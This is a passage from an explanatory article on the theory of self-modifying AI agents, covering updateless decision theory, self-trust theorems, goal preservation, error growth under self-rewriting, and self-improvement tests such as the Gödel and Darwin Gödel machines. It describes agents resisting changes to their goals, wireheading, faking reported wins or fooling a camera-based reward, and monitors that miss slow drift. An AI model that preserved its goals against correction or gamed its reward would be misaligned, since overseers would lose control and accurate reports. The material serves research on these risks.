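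So rewiring is worth no more than the best ordinary choice.

Lines 2 and 3 are true of any list of options. In line 6, the robot derives its trust using its knowledge of how it will choose, without knowing what it will choose. In line 5, it assumes that it isn't in a situation like the one with the buttons, which is a substantial assumption even for the robot. On its own, the hill road rates higher only if the robot is more than 7/9 sure that it will take the large battery.

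Line 4 rests on the strongest assumption. The robot must expect at least 10 from taking "whichever road belongs to the best combination", even though it may not have finished the calculation that would show this is the hill road. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they admit that the assumption almost violates the principle that an agent can't foresee its successor's choices.

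If the robot thought its afternoon calculations were unreliable and expected only 7 from leaving the choice of road open, it would prefer to rewire itself to take the valley road and get 8. That would be sensible if the calculations really were unreliable. The theorem shows that an agent with enough confidence in its later choices has no reason to override them, but it doesn't show where that confidence should come from.

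Fine-Grained Fairness is also more questionable than it looks, because it treats forcing a choice now as equivalent to making the same choice later. A critic in the forum debate on UDT pointed out that the two choices can correlate with different things. If a programmer decides now what a machine will do, her decision probably correlates with the decisions of other programmers. If the machine becomes vastly more intelligent and decides for itself a thousand years later, its decision probably correlates with those of other such machines. The programmer may not want it to act on correlations that she doesn't share. A defender of UDT replied that any theorem of this kind has to assume that the world responds to what agents do and not to how they decide. That seems right, but one would like the theorem to cover exactly this case, in which an agent has a much more capable successor.

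Demski and colleagues expect that Limited Self-Modification can be relaxed substantially, but not completely. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because some of the consequences are always still to come. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treat self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work. *Communication & Trust* allows every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, which is more realistic because a machine could, for example, drop its own battery.

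### Learning what one's choices are worth

An agent might gain confidence in its calculations by watching how they turn out. The leading model of this is *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes. Each probability is like the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A system is a logical inductor if no trader that runs efficiently on a computer can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

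A logical inductor only has to be hard to exploit. This is a weaker requirement than the traditional one, that nobody should be able to sell an agent a set of bets that is sure to lose. Someone who has worked out more of the mathematics than the agent can always sell it such a set.

The inductor therefore has a form of self-trust. If its prices today regularly disagreed with what it expected its prices to be later, a trader could profit from the difference. So in the long run, conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above 0.9, the inductor now gives that sentence a probability of at least about 0.9, even if it doesn't know what the later probability will be.

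Sam Eisenstat used logical induction to prove a limited result about self-modification. His agent picks 0 or 1 each day, and its utility depends on the whole sequence of picks. It considers letting a fixed program make the next few picks. The agent eventually expects to gain nothing by this if it expects as much utility from "whatever I pick" as from its best particular pick. It must also still expect this when it imagines that the program made a few of its past picks, so the assumption resembles Faith in Joint Argmax.

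The result covers only programs that the agent can run completely in advance, which excludes any program that reacts to what it observes. It also leaves out predictors, because the utility depends only on what the agent picks. Such an agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The number of days has to stay fixed as well. The agent first trusts itself for one day, then extends that trust to two days by thinking about itself a day later. Each extra day adds a little doubt. A researcher who wrote up the proof compares the agent to a swimmer thinking of swimming to an island that keeps receding. The swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach it, but still stay on the beach because she doesn't trust herself to keep swimming.

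*Tiling Without Omniscience* addresses the third theorem's assumptions. Suppose the agent's expectation in line 4 may be too low by up to ε. The error doesn't grow through the remaining lines, so the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. If the delivery robot undervalues its later choice by 0.5, it might accept a loss of up to 0.5 to rewire itself.

The paper then has the agent face the same situation repeatedly and learn from its rewards. The average error and the average appeal of self-modification both fall to zero. These averages can fall to zero even if the agent keeps making large mistakes, as long as they become rare enough, such as on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. But if the best combination is better than the second best by some fixed amount, the agent picks the best one in a share of rounds that approaches 100%.

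Lines 5 and 6 need similar treatment, because an agent that hasn't finished its calculations can also be wrong about which option rates highest. The paper gives three ways to ensure that line 5 holds. First, the agent's choice in one situation might carry no information about its choice in the other, though this is a strong assumption when the same program makes both choices. A weaker condition is that the agent's actual morning choice is the best one whatever it chooses in the afternoon. Third, the agent can commit itself to keep trying every combination, though less and less often. An agent that played the button game every evening would then sometimes press green twice and learn that this pays $10.

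The third way needs no assumptions about how the payoffs are arranged, and the agent doesn't have to try rewiring itself, because by Fine-Grained Fairness it learns as much by pretending to. But the agent has to be able to tolerate the worst combinations. The paper acknowledges that an agent with only one round can't use this method, and an agent choosing a successor may well have only one round.

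### Bound by an early guess

All these results use the agent's prior to evaluate its later choices, so a bad prior can do lasting damage. Suppose a UDT agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards admire agents who update on evidence in the ordinary way and pay $1,000 to any visitor who would refuse a counterfactual mugger on Earth. A policy of paying the mugger is worth 0.5 × $45 = $22.50, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500.

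The agent then sees that it is on Earth. An agent that updates would disregard Lizard World and, if it could bind itself before the mugger's next toss, would commit to paying. The UDT agent also knows that it is on Earth, but it still gives Lizard World half the weight when it decides, so it will refuse every mugger it meets. Good's theorem on the value of free evidence doesn't help, because the agent already has the evidence and has decided not to act on it. Self-modification wouldn't help either, because the agent's policy is already the best one available according to its prior.

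One objection is that any agent with odd enough beliefs will behave oddly. Someone who is convinced that God rewards people after death for avoiding apples will never eat one, whether or not she updates. But an agent that updates can drop beliefs that the evidence refutes, while a UDT agent can keep acting for the sake of a possibility that it knows to be false. Another objection is that for every world where some behaviour is rewarded, there may be another where it is punished, so the two cancel out. Some presumably do, but it would be surprising if they all did.

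Designers could try to give the agent a sensible prior. This is hard if the agent is also uncertain about mathematics, because its prior is then what it believed before it had done much thinking. Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible", since a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They want the agent to act as though it had updated on its calculations whenever that helps, as the player does when Omega takes the demonstration tosses into account. They don't yet know how to achieve this, partly because it's unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns just by thinking.

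Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that priors could trap even superintelligent agents. Yudkowsky objected that UDT doesn't require anyone to avoid learning. For an updateless agent, learning means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted, so the information can't harm it. Soto agreed, but answered that the past self must still decide, before it knows much, which information should affect which actions. Letting an action depend on more information helps the agent respond well in some situations but lets other agents exploit it elsewhere. Agents with different priors will make this trade-off differently and may commit to policies that clash.

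A commenter suggested that agents update on the results of calculations but not on observations, so that no agent has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that every agent would distinguish the two in the same way, or would give up the advantage of ignoring the distinction.

### Keeping an open mind

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider an agent whose prior leaves out an important possibility. Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Macé and colleagues worry that this kind of incentive to commit first will lead early AI systems to commit before they have thought things through.

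Alice plays against a driver who can predict her. She plans never to swerve and expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve. She values that outcome at 0, swerving herself at −1, and a crash at −10. But the predictor keeps going. Alice now considers for the first time the possibility that some drivers are crazy and never swerve.

If Alice is *closed-minded*, she sticks to her plan. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what prior she should have had if she had thought of crazy drivers at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If she now thinks she should have given crazy drivers a probability of 1/2, keeping going is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. She would do the same for any probability above 1/10. She has replaced her prior with one that covers more possibilities, which isn't updating in the ordinary sense.

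A sane predictor can exploit this. He foresees that if he keeps going, Alice will think of crazy drivers and swerve. He therefore keeps going, and she gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no updateless agent can always avoid such exploitation and also always follow the best policy according to its improved prior. They prefer to follow the best policy and accept the exploitation.

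So an open-minded agent might not stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues think it might rewrite itself to be closed-minded for any of three reasons: being open-minded takes more computation, it could lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't endorse now, or other agents might treat a closed-minded agent better, as in Alice's situation.

Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, proposes a more definite rule. Suppose people want a machine to fill the universe with either rainbows or puppies, but they don't know which. The odds are even, and the machine will find out within seconds of being switched on. Rainbows are worth 100 if people value rainbows, and puppies are worth 90 if they value puppies. A UDT machine makes whichever thing people turn out to value, as one would hope, because this policy has an expected utility of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

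But people might also care what happens in the world that isn't real. People who value one thing might value it just as much in the world where they value the other. Always making rainbows is then worth (100 + 100)/2 = 100, while making what people actually value is still worth 95. So the machine makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

Demski proposes treating the choice of policy as a bargain between the two hypotheses about human values. Without an agreement, the machine makes whatever the evidence favours, which scores 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. The machine may choose another policy only if neither score falls, and among such policies it picks the one with the largest product of gains. It can't choose to always make rainbows, because that would reduce the score under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0.

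The rule has trouble with hypotheses that are exact opposites. One can gain only if the other loses, so neither can gain and the product of gains is always zero. A single such pair makes the machine indifferent to improvements that would benefit every other hypothesis.

A commenter argued that the problem doesn't need solving. If people care equally about both worlds whichever hypothesis is true, it doesn't matter which world they are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this is correct if even odds are the best description of what people want. But if the odds describe their uncertainty about what they really want, making only rainbows would be a disaster for people who turn out to want puppies, and the machine could have avoided it.

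A UDT machine that began with even odds would reason as the commenter does. If it got the chance to adopt the bargaining rule, it would calculate that it was giving up 100 for 95 and refuse. Its designers would therefore have to build the rule in before switching it on.

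## A nearly perfect optimiser may rewrite itself at every step

The updateless machine rejects the bargaining rule because the rule scores worse by the machine's current standard. The same reasoning can lead an agent to protect its goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost every self-improving AI system will try to prevent changes to its utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome.

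Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates this with an agent that loves books. If an arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them, it has the same reason to refuse as Gandhi has to refuse the pill that would make him want to kill. Rewriting also has unusually lasting effects, because the benefit of a faster algorithm and the harm from a slightly altered goal both continue for the rest of the agent's existence. Omohundro therefore expects such agents to study themselves closely before they change anything.

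He allows a few exceptions. An agent might want its stored utility function to have the value zero, which it could achieve only by rewriting the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to need. Carl Shulman suggested a more realistic case, in which an agent makes itself want revenge even when revenge leaves it worse off, and lets others see this to deter attacks. This resembles the CDT program that rewrites itself to refuse blackmail before a blackmailer reads its code.

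The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks arguments of this kind prove less than people suppose. As Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable*, Gallow finds that an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards preserving them, but not guaranteed to do so.

### Three ways to look ahead

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. At each step, their agent acts on the world and picks the policy it will use for its next choice. It can keep its current policy or switch to any other.

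Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. The agent cares less about later steps, so it multiplies utility by a *discount factor* γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later, 0.81 two steps later, and so on. The agent can therefore expect a total of at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, or 1/(1 − γ) in general.

Suppose the agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. If it plays well, it earns an average of 0.6 per step, which is worth 6 in total. It then discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command instead of a move and change its utility function to one that assigns 1 to every situation. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

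| Agent | Whose goal does it use to judge a future step? | Who does it think will choose at that step? | What does it think of the command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its goal at that step | Either its present or its future self | Worth 10, so it types it |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | Makes no difference |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future self | Ruins its chess, so it refuses |

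The *hedonistic* agent compares 10 with 6 and types the command. After that, it no longer cares how it plays, and Everitt and colleagues worry that it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score.

The *ignorant* agent judges by its present goal, but it assumes that its present policy will keep making the choices even if it rewrites itself. It therefore expects 6 with or without the command. This gives it no reason to seek or avoid rewriting itself, so it may do it by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

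The *realistic* agent also judges by its present goal but correctly predicts what its successor would do. A successor that values every position equally highly would have no reason to play well. If it earned 0.1 per step, the command would be worth only about 1, so the agent keeps playing chess.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also choose optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so it expects less utility from this successor than from keeping its present policy, and it won't switch. Its next policy must therefore be optimal too, and the same argument applies to every later policy. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster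 program that makes the same choices.

An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that *some* optimal policy does not modify itself. That is less reassuring, because the ignorant agent also has such a policy.

The theorem assumes that the world doesn't react to the rewriting itself, so it doesn't cover the predictor who scans a program's code before filling the boxes, or the enemies who hold back because they can see that the agent is inclined to take revenge. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the chess program to report wins that never happened, since this would leave the agent's utility function unchanged.

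A realistic agent may also preserve too much. Designers often make a learning program try random actions occasionally so that it doesn't get stuck with false beliefs about the world. The program usually estimates that these experiments lower its expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop making them. It would then resemble the agent that never learns the right-hand path is fine because it never takes it.

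### Marian's wall

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. In a version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, and she leaves it half painted. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

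The critic who put the example this way replied that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she doesn't press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows that she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that it is normally irrational for people to throw away something they will need, but not when that thing is the goal itself, because by the time the goal fails it is no longer theirs.

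Others in the discussion suspected that Southan and colleagues were describing the hedonistic agent, or one that doesn't plan ahead at all. Southan rejected both readings. He said that abandoning a goal needn't satisfy anyone, and that he and his colleagues weren't predicting what agents will do. They were arguing only that an agent that dropped its goal would not be making a mistake about means.

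The critic seems right about Marian, because on the first day she is deciding whether the wall will end up blue, which she cares about. But the theorem holds either way, because Everitt and colleagues specify how a realistic agent ranks its options and work out what it will do, without claiming that every rational agent must rank them that way. Southan accepts that there may be other reasons to expect AI systems to keep their goals, such as the way people build them.

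### Errors that stay the same size

The theorem requires perfect choices, which no real agent makes. Tětek and colleagues keep the model and the realistic way of looking ahead, but give the agent small errors of four kinds. For each kind, they work out the most the agent can lose from any given step onwards. The figures below use an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9. With that discount factor, no agent can lose more than 10.

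Suppose first that the agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. Its worst-case loss is

2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

The 2 appears because the agent can underrate the best action and overrate a worse one. If one action is worth 1 and another 0.98, the agent may rate both at 0.99. It may then take the worse one every time and lose 0.02 per step.

An agent can also have wrong *beliefs*. Suppose that the probability it gives to any event at the next step is off by at most ε. Its worst-case loss is then at most

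2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) = 20 − 18.35 = 1.65.

Wrong beliefs can do more harm than a wrong utility function because their effects accumulate. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step until it breaks down. It never breaks down in low gear, but in high gear it has a 2% chance of breaking down at each step. An agent that believes the chance is 1% in both gears has no reason to prefer low gear. If it always uses high gear, it can expect to earn about 8.5, instead of the 10 it would earn in low gear.

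The agent may also be too impatient. Let c be the correct discount factor, and let h be the number of steps it takes for the agent's own discounting to halve the value of a reward. When the agent's discount factor is close to 1, its worst-case loss is about

(2cʰ − 1)/(1 − c).

If the agent uses a discount factor of 0.89 instead of the correct 0.9, h is about 6, so the agent values the next six steps as much as all later steps put together. It would therefore be willing to choose a plan that earns 1 per step for six steps and nothing afterwards over one that earns nothing for six steps and 1 per step for ever. Under the correct discount factor, the second plan is better by about 0.69, which is the agent's loss.

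None of these three losses grows, however long the agent runs or however often it rewrites itself. The agent still chooses perfectly given its goal, beliefs and discount factor, even though one of them is slightly wrong, so the 2016 theorem applies. Each successor acts on the same error as its parent, as with the robot that believed cable 7 was dead.

### The error that grows

The fourth kind of agent, which Tětek and colleagues call an *ε-optimiser*, has the right goal, beliefs and discount factor but chooses imprecisely. The gain it expects from its choice, including everything that follows, is at most ε below the best it could get. If ε is 0.01, it gives up at most a thousandth of the possible 10.

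If this agent can rewrite itself, its successor at step t can lose an average of up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹, counted from that step, with a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

| Step | Largest possible loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.026 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.0 |
| 67 and later | 10 |

To see how this can happen, take a successor that earns 1 at every step up to step 66 and nothing from step 67 on. Anyone who depends on it at step 67 loses everything. But at step 1, that loss is worth only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶ = 0.0096, which is within the agent's tolerance of 0.01. (If the successor stopped working one step earlier, the loss would be 0.0106, and an agent with this tolerance couldn't choose it.)

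In the example Tětek and colleagues use for their proof, the agent rewrites itself into a new version at every step. The first 66 versions act perfectly in the world, and every later version does nothing useful. Version 1 is a 0.01-optimiser, but version 2 is one step closer to the collapse, so its loss is 0.0106. Each rewrite divides the loss by 0.9, which makes it about 11% larger. In the crude model where a flaw changes by a factor of r each round, r is 1.11 here, so the flaw grows.

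Whether this is a flaw depends on the standard. By version 1's discounted goal, the loss stays at 0.0096, and Tětek and colleagues agree that there is nothing to worry about if that goal is all anyone cares about. But designers may make an agent discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. They may care about step 67 as much as about step 1, and the agent's calculations don't reflect that.

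An unlikely loss can fall within the agent's tolerance, just as a distant one can. In a case adapted from Tětek and colleagues, the successor works perfectly unless a rare signal appears at the first step, in which case it earns nothing from step 2 onward. If the signal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, the expected loss is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which is within tolerance.

Tětek and colleagues doubt that knowing it chose imprecisely would necessarily help the agent protect itself, since it would have to use the same imprecise reasoning to act on that knowledge. For example, it might consider a rule against rewriting itself. But at step 1 the rule would prevent a loss of only 0.0096, and the agent can overlook a benefit of that size as easily as it overlooked the loss.

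Greater precision doesn't delay the maximum loss by much. If the agent's error were 10,000 times smaller, the bound would still reach its maximum at step 154. Patience delays it longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the most the agent can lose is 100, and the bound doesn't reach that until step 918. But patience also makes wrong beliefs far more harmful. The loss they cause doesn't grow over time, but an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs could now make it lose up to 99.5 of the 100. Even the agent with the two gears would lose about 66 by always using high gear.

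### What drives the result

Tětek and colleagues compare the rewriting agent with one that can't rewrite itself. They assume that the second agent stays within 0.01 of the best at every step, but the rewriting agent has to meet this standard only at step 1. Much of the gap between the two agents comes from this difference. A program that never rewrites itself could count its steps, work perfectly for 66 of them and then stop. It would be a 0.01-optimiser at the start and would lose just as much as the rewriting agent at step 67.

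The comparison is still reasonable if the error comes from the agent's machinery. A chess engine that searches eight moves ahead does so in every position, so it is about as careful late in the game as at the beginning. Once it can replace its search procedure, this is no longer certain. So the danger lies in discarding whatever kept the error small. If each successor also stayed within 0.01 of the best at its own step, the loss would never exceed 0.01. (*The Self-Improvement Problem* finds a similar gap between one round and many for programs that must pass a test.)

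Discounting is just as important. If the agent cared equally about every step of a task with a fixed end, a loss of one unit of utility at step 67 would still count as one unit when viewed from step 1, so the agent couldn't overlook it. Tětek and colleagues leave the undiscounted case for future work. They use exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, because it keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time. Exponential discounting also makes the bound grow exponentially. If the weight of step t were 1/t² instead, the loss the agent could overlook at that step would grow only in proportion to t². But such an agent might plan to wait for a larger reward and then change its mind as a smaller one came closer.

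The worst-case assumption matters in a different way. The agent has no reason to either choose or avoid a successor that collapses at step 67, because everything after step 66 is worth less to it than its margin of error. What happens after step 66 therefore depends on which successors are available. Most programs that work well for 66 steps will presumably also work at step 67, though one that slowly fills up its memory might not.

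Tětek and colleagues also consider random errors in goals and beliefs. In their examples, the average loss is at least 0.05 for a wrong utility function and 0.11 for wrong beliefs, compared with worst-case bounds of 0.2 and 1.65. They give no average for imprecise choice, the only one of these errors that can grow. They don't claim that every such agent would do as badly as the bound allows, but they would find exponential deterioration worrying even if it were much slower. They study the worst case because they want guarantees for powerful systems, which an average can't provide.

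A typical case can be very different from the one in the theorem. *Gödel Agent* (2024) describes a small experiment with a program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code. In 100 attempts to improve at a set of maths problems, the program's performance dropped temporarily in 92, but it ended up worse than it began in only 14. It could undo many of its mistakes by returning to an earlier version when its results got worse. The agent in the theorem, by contrast, makes a mistake that doesn't show in its results until step 67.

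Both theorems assume the agent can make any change to itself at any time. This makes the 2016 theorem stronger, because an agent that wouldn't misuse an unlimited ability to change itself wouldn't misuse a limited one. But the 2020 result may not apply to a more limited agent, which might have no ruinous successor to choose. Tětek and colleagues reply that, given enough time, an agent in a complicated world might turn a limited ability to change itself into an almost unlimited one.

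They also assume that nobody corrects the agent from outside. An overseer who restored the original version every ten steps would keep the largest possible loss below 0.03, but would have to do so routinely rather than wait for signs of trouble. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for monitoring self-improving models, measures how far each version has moved from the first, because a slow drift could go unnoticed if each version were compared only with the one before it. That should help with gradual changes, but it wouldn't help in the worst case if the monitor looked only at behaviour, because the first 66 versions all behave identically.

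Finally, both papers treat the agent as separate from its environment. The agent rewrites itself through special actions whose effects it knows, and the world can't alter its program. If the agent is part of the world, it is hard to say which actions count as self-modification. The separation also supports the reassuring result about beliefs, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent's probabilities stay within 0.01 of the truth whatever it does to itself.

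*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It considers agents that can rewrite how they learn. It draws on a 2025 result by Wang and colleagues that a change can improve an agent's expected performance while making it worse at learning later. Suppose a forecasting program keeps switching to more flexible models because each one fits its past data better. A flexible enough model can fit any past data perfectly, including chance patterns, and still predict badly. General guarantees of learning hold only if there is a fixed limit on how flexible the program's models can become. Without a limit, the program may reach a point where corrections teach it nothing beyond the cases they cover. Its beliefs could then get worse from one version to the next, even if it always chose perfectly by its own standards.

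## A program that keeps any new version that passes its test

A self-improving program can run a simple loop instead of estimating what each possible successor is worth. The current version proposes a new one, and if the new version passes an acceptance test, it takes over and makes the next proposal. The program's decision rule is then "keep whatever passes". By the designers' standard, this rule is flawed wherever the measured score from the test differs from the true score, which is what they care about.

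### Accepting only what it can prove

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program whose acceptance test is a mathematical proof. The *Gödel machine* starts with one part that deals with the outside world, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that takes computing time into account. The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, it runs the replacement, which may rewrite any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

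Schmidhuber proves that every switch the machine makes is *globally optimal*, in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for the proof searcher to find something else. The machine compares only one replacement with its present code, but the value of keeping that code includes whatever the searcher would find later. Suppose the machine would earn 50 over its lifetime if it never replaced its code, and 60 if it switched to a replacement that deletes the searcher. If the searcher would otherwise find a replacement worth 80 next week, then keeping the present code is worth 80, and a machine with true axioms can't prove that it should switch.

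The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false, like the maintenance robot's axiom that cable 7 was dead. The machine may then prove that a harmful change is good. The theorem also takes the utility function as given, so it doesn't rule out errors there. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom states that total reward rises by 3 whenever two input bits both read 1. If the designers connected those bits to a camera that checks for clean floors, the machine might find a valid proof that it should hold a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera.

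The machine also has to reject any rewrite it can't prove useful, and because of Löb's theorem, that includes some harmless ones. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because people can't do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. That argument seems hasty, since people adopt new software on much weaker evidence than proof, and they are often right to.

### A candidate that does the opposite

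In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic test that always halts can accept every real improvement and nothing else, even if it demands less than a proof. Avoiding only one kind of mistake is easy, since a test can reject everything to avoid accepting a bad version, or accept everything to avoid missing a good one.

For the proof, let a program's true score be 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. The old program prints 0, so its true score is 0. Suppose the perfect test exists, and write a candidate, the *contrarian*, that runs the test on whether the contrarian should replace the old program. The contrarian then prints 0 if the test accepts and 1 if the test rejects.

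Suppose the test accepts the contrarian. Then the contrarian prints 0 and is no improvement, so the test has accepted a bad version. If the test rejects it, the contrarian prints 1 and is a real improvement, so the test has missed a good one. The test always halts, so one of these must happen, and either way the test isn't perfect. (The contrarian needs a copy of its own code to put the question. A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that someone can write such a program.)

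The same proof works for any true score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Making the test random doesn't help either. If a test tosses coins and gives the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, then running it on every possible sequence of tosses and taking the majority verdict would give a perfect test without coins. Keeping the test's code secret makes a contrarian harder to write, but one still exists, and a program given enough verdicts can learn to predict them.

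Moser and colleagues also consider an easier task, in which the test only has to pick one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one, rather than judge every candidate. The test may also read the code of the program that makes the list. This is still impossible, because the list can consist of copies of the old program and one candidate that prints 1 unless the test picks it.

These worst-case results don't show that ordinary updates will wrongly pass ordinary tests, and they don't apply to a test that uses a person's input. A proof-checking test like the Gödel machine's never accepts a bad version if its axioms are true, but it must miss infinitely many improvements. To prove that a new program is better than an old one, it has to prove that the old one never prints 1. Some old programs never print 1 because they run for ever, and no sound proof system can prove that all of these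 programs run for ever.

### Five improvements that make things worse

Real tests have time limits. Suppose the test runs each of a fixed number of candidates for at most T steps and counts any that haven't finished as failures. The test can then find an improvement in the *measured* score whenever a candidate offers one, and it never accepts anything else. The contrarian no longer causes a problem. It has to run the whole test before it can print anything, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

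Moser and colleagues then show that this guarantees little about the true score. In their example, the first version solves all ten tasks, but always slightly too slowly for the test. Each new version solves one more task quickly enough but no longer solves another at all.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
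| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test accepts all five updates. The measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. Nobody has tried to fool the test, and no program refers to itself. A programmer who only wanted faster answers could propose all of these updates.

The true score here gives full credit for slow answers. If the owner needs every answer within the time limit, version 5 really is the best. The problem arises when the limit exists only because testing is expensive.

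Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for everyday use and re-testing with a larger budget from time to time. If the larger budget is long enough for the slow answers, then in a re-test after two rounds, version 2 scores 8 and version 0 scores 10. The designers can then go back to version 0 if they kept a copy. Re-testing version 2 alone would not reveal the loss, since 8 out of 10 looks respectable. The larger budget is still finite, though, and Moser and colleagues do not determine how fast the true score could fall if the program adapts to the schedule of re-tests.

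Besides slow answers, a test can miss differences between two rules on inputs it doesn't include. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example. One rule looks at the last two binary digits of a number and answers 1 if exactly one of them is a 1, and 0 otherwise. The other reports the third digit from the end. Both rules answer 0, 1 and 1 on the test inputs 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. On the number 1, or 001, the first rule answers 1 and the second answers 0.

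Replacing the 6 with a 1 would make three tests enough for every number, if the testers know in advance that the right answer depends only on whether a fixed subset of the last three binary digits contains an odd number of ones. There are eight such rules, and the answers for 3, 5 and 1 rule out all but one. But Lu proves that no general procedure can extract this kind of knowledge from the code of an arbitrary program.

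Choosing tests more carefully still helps. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Cheng and colleagues that searches for small sets of tests that catch altered programs. On one coding agent, these tests rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed its behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the project's own tests. They still let through about two in five of those revisions, and they rejected 4% of the revisions that changed nothing.

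### Benchmarks in place of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-improving program that relies on benchmarks because proving that a change will help is impractical. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another, and the only way to find out is to try it.

The system starts with one coding agent, a short Python program that lets the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet run commands and edit files. The model never changes. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an existing agent as a parent. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then takes a coding test, either SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, or Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

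The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. The improvements were the kind a human programmer might make. Later agents could replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file. They also tried a problem several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is less strict than the loop it is based on, because it archives every agent that can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent. It favors agents with high scores and few children when choosing parents. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have lost that lineage. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, progress was much worse, because one bad change hindered all the changes after it.

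### Did the gains carry over?

Picking the version with the best test score out of many makes luck look like progress. Suppose 80 agents each solve 20% of tasks on average, and each takes a 60-task test. The highest score will average about 33%. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing their strongest SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks. Luck alone can't plausibly explain a rise to 50%.

Polyglot gives a clearer measure. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14% to 38%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, most of which the search hadn't used, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. About two-thirds of the gain on the 50 tasks therefore carried over to the full benchmark.

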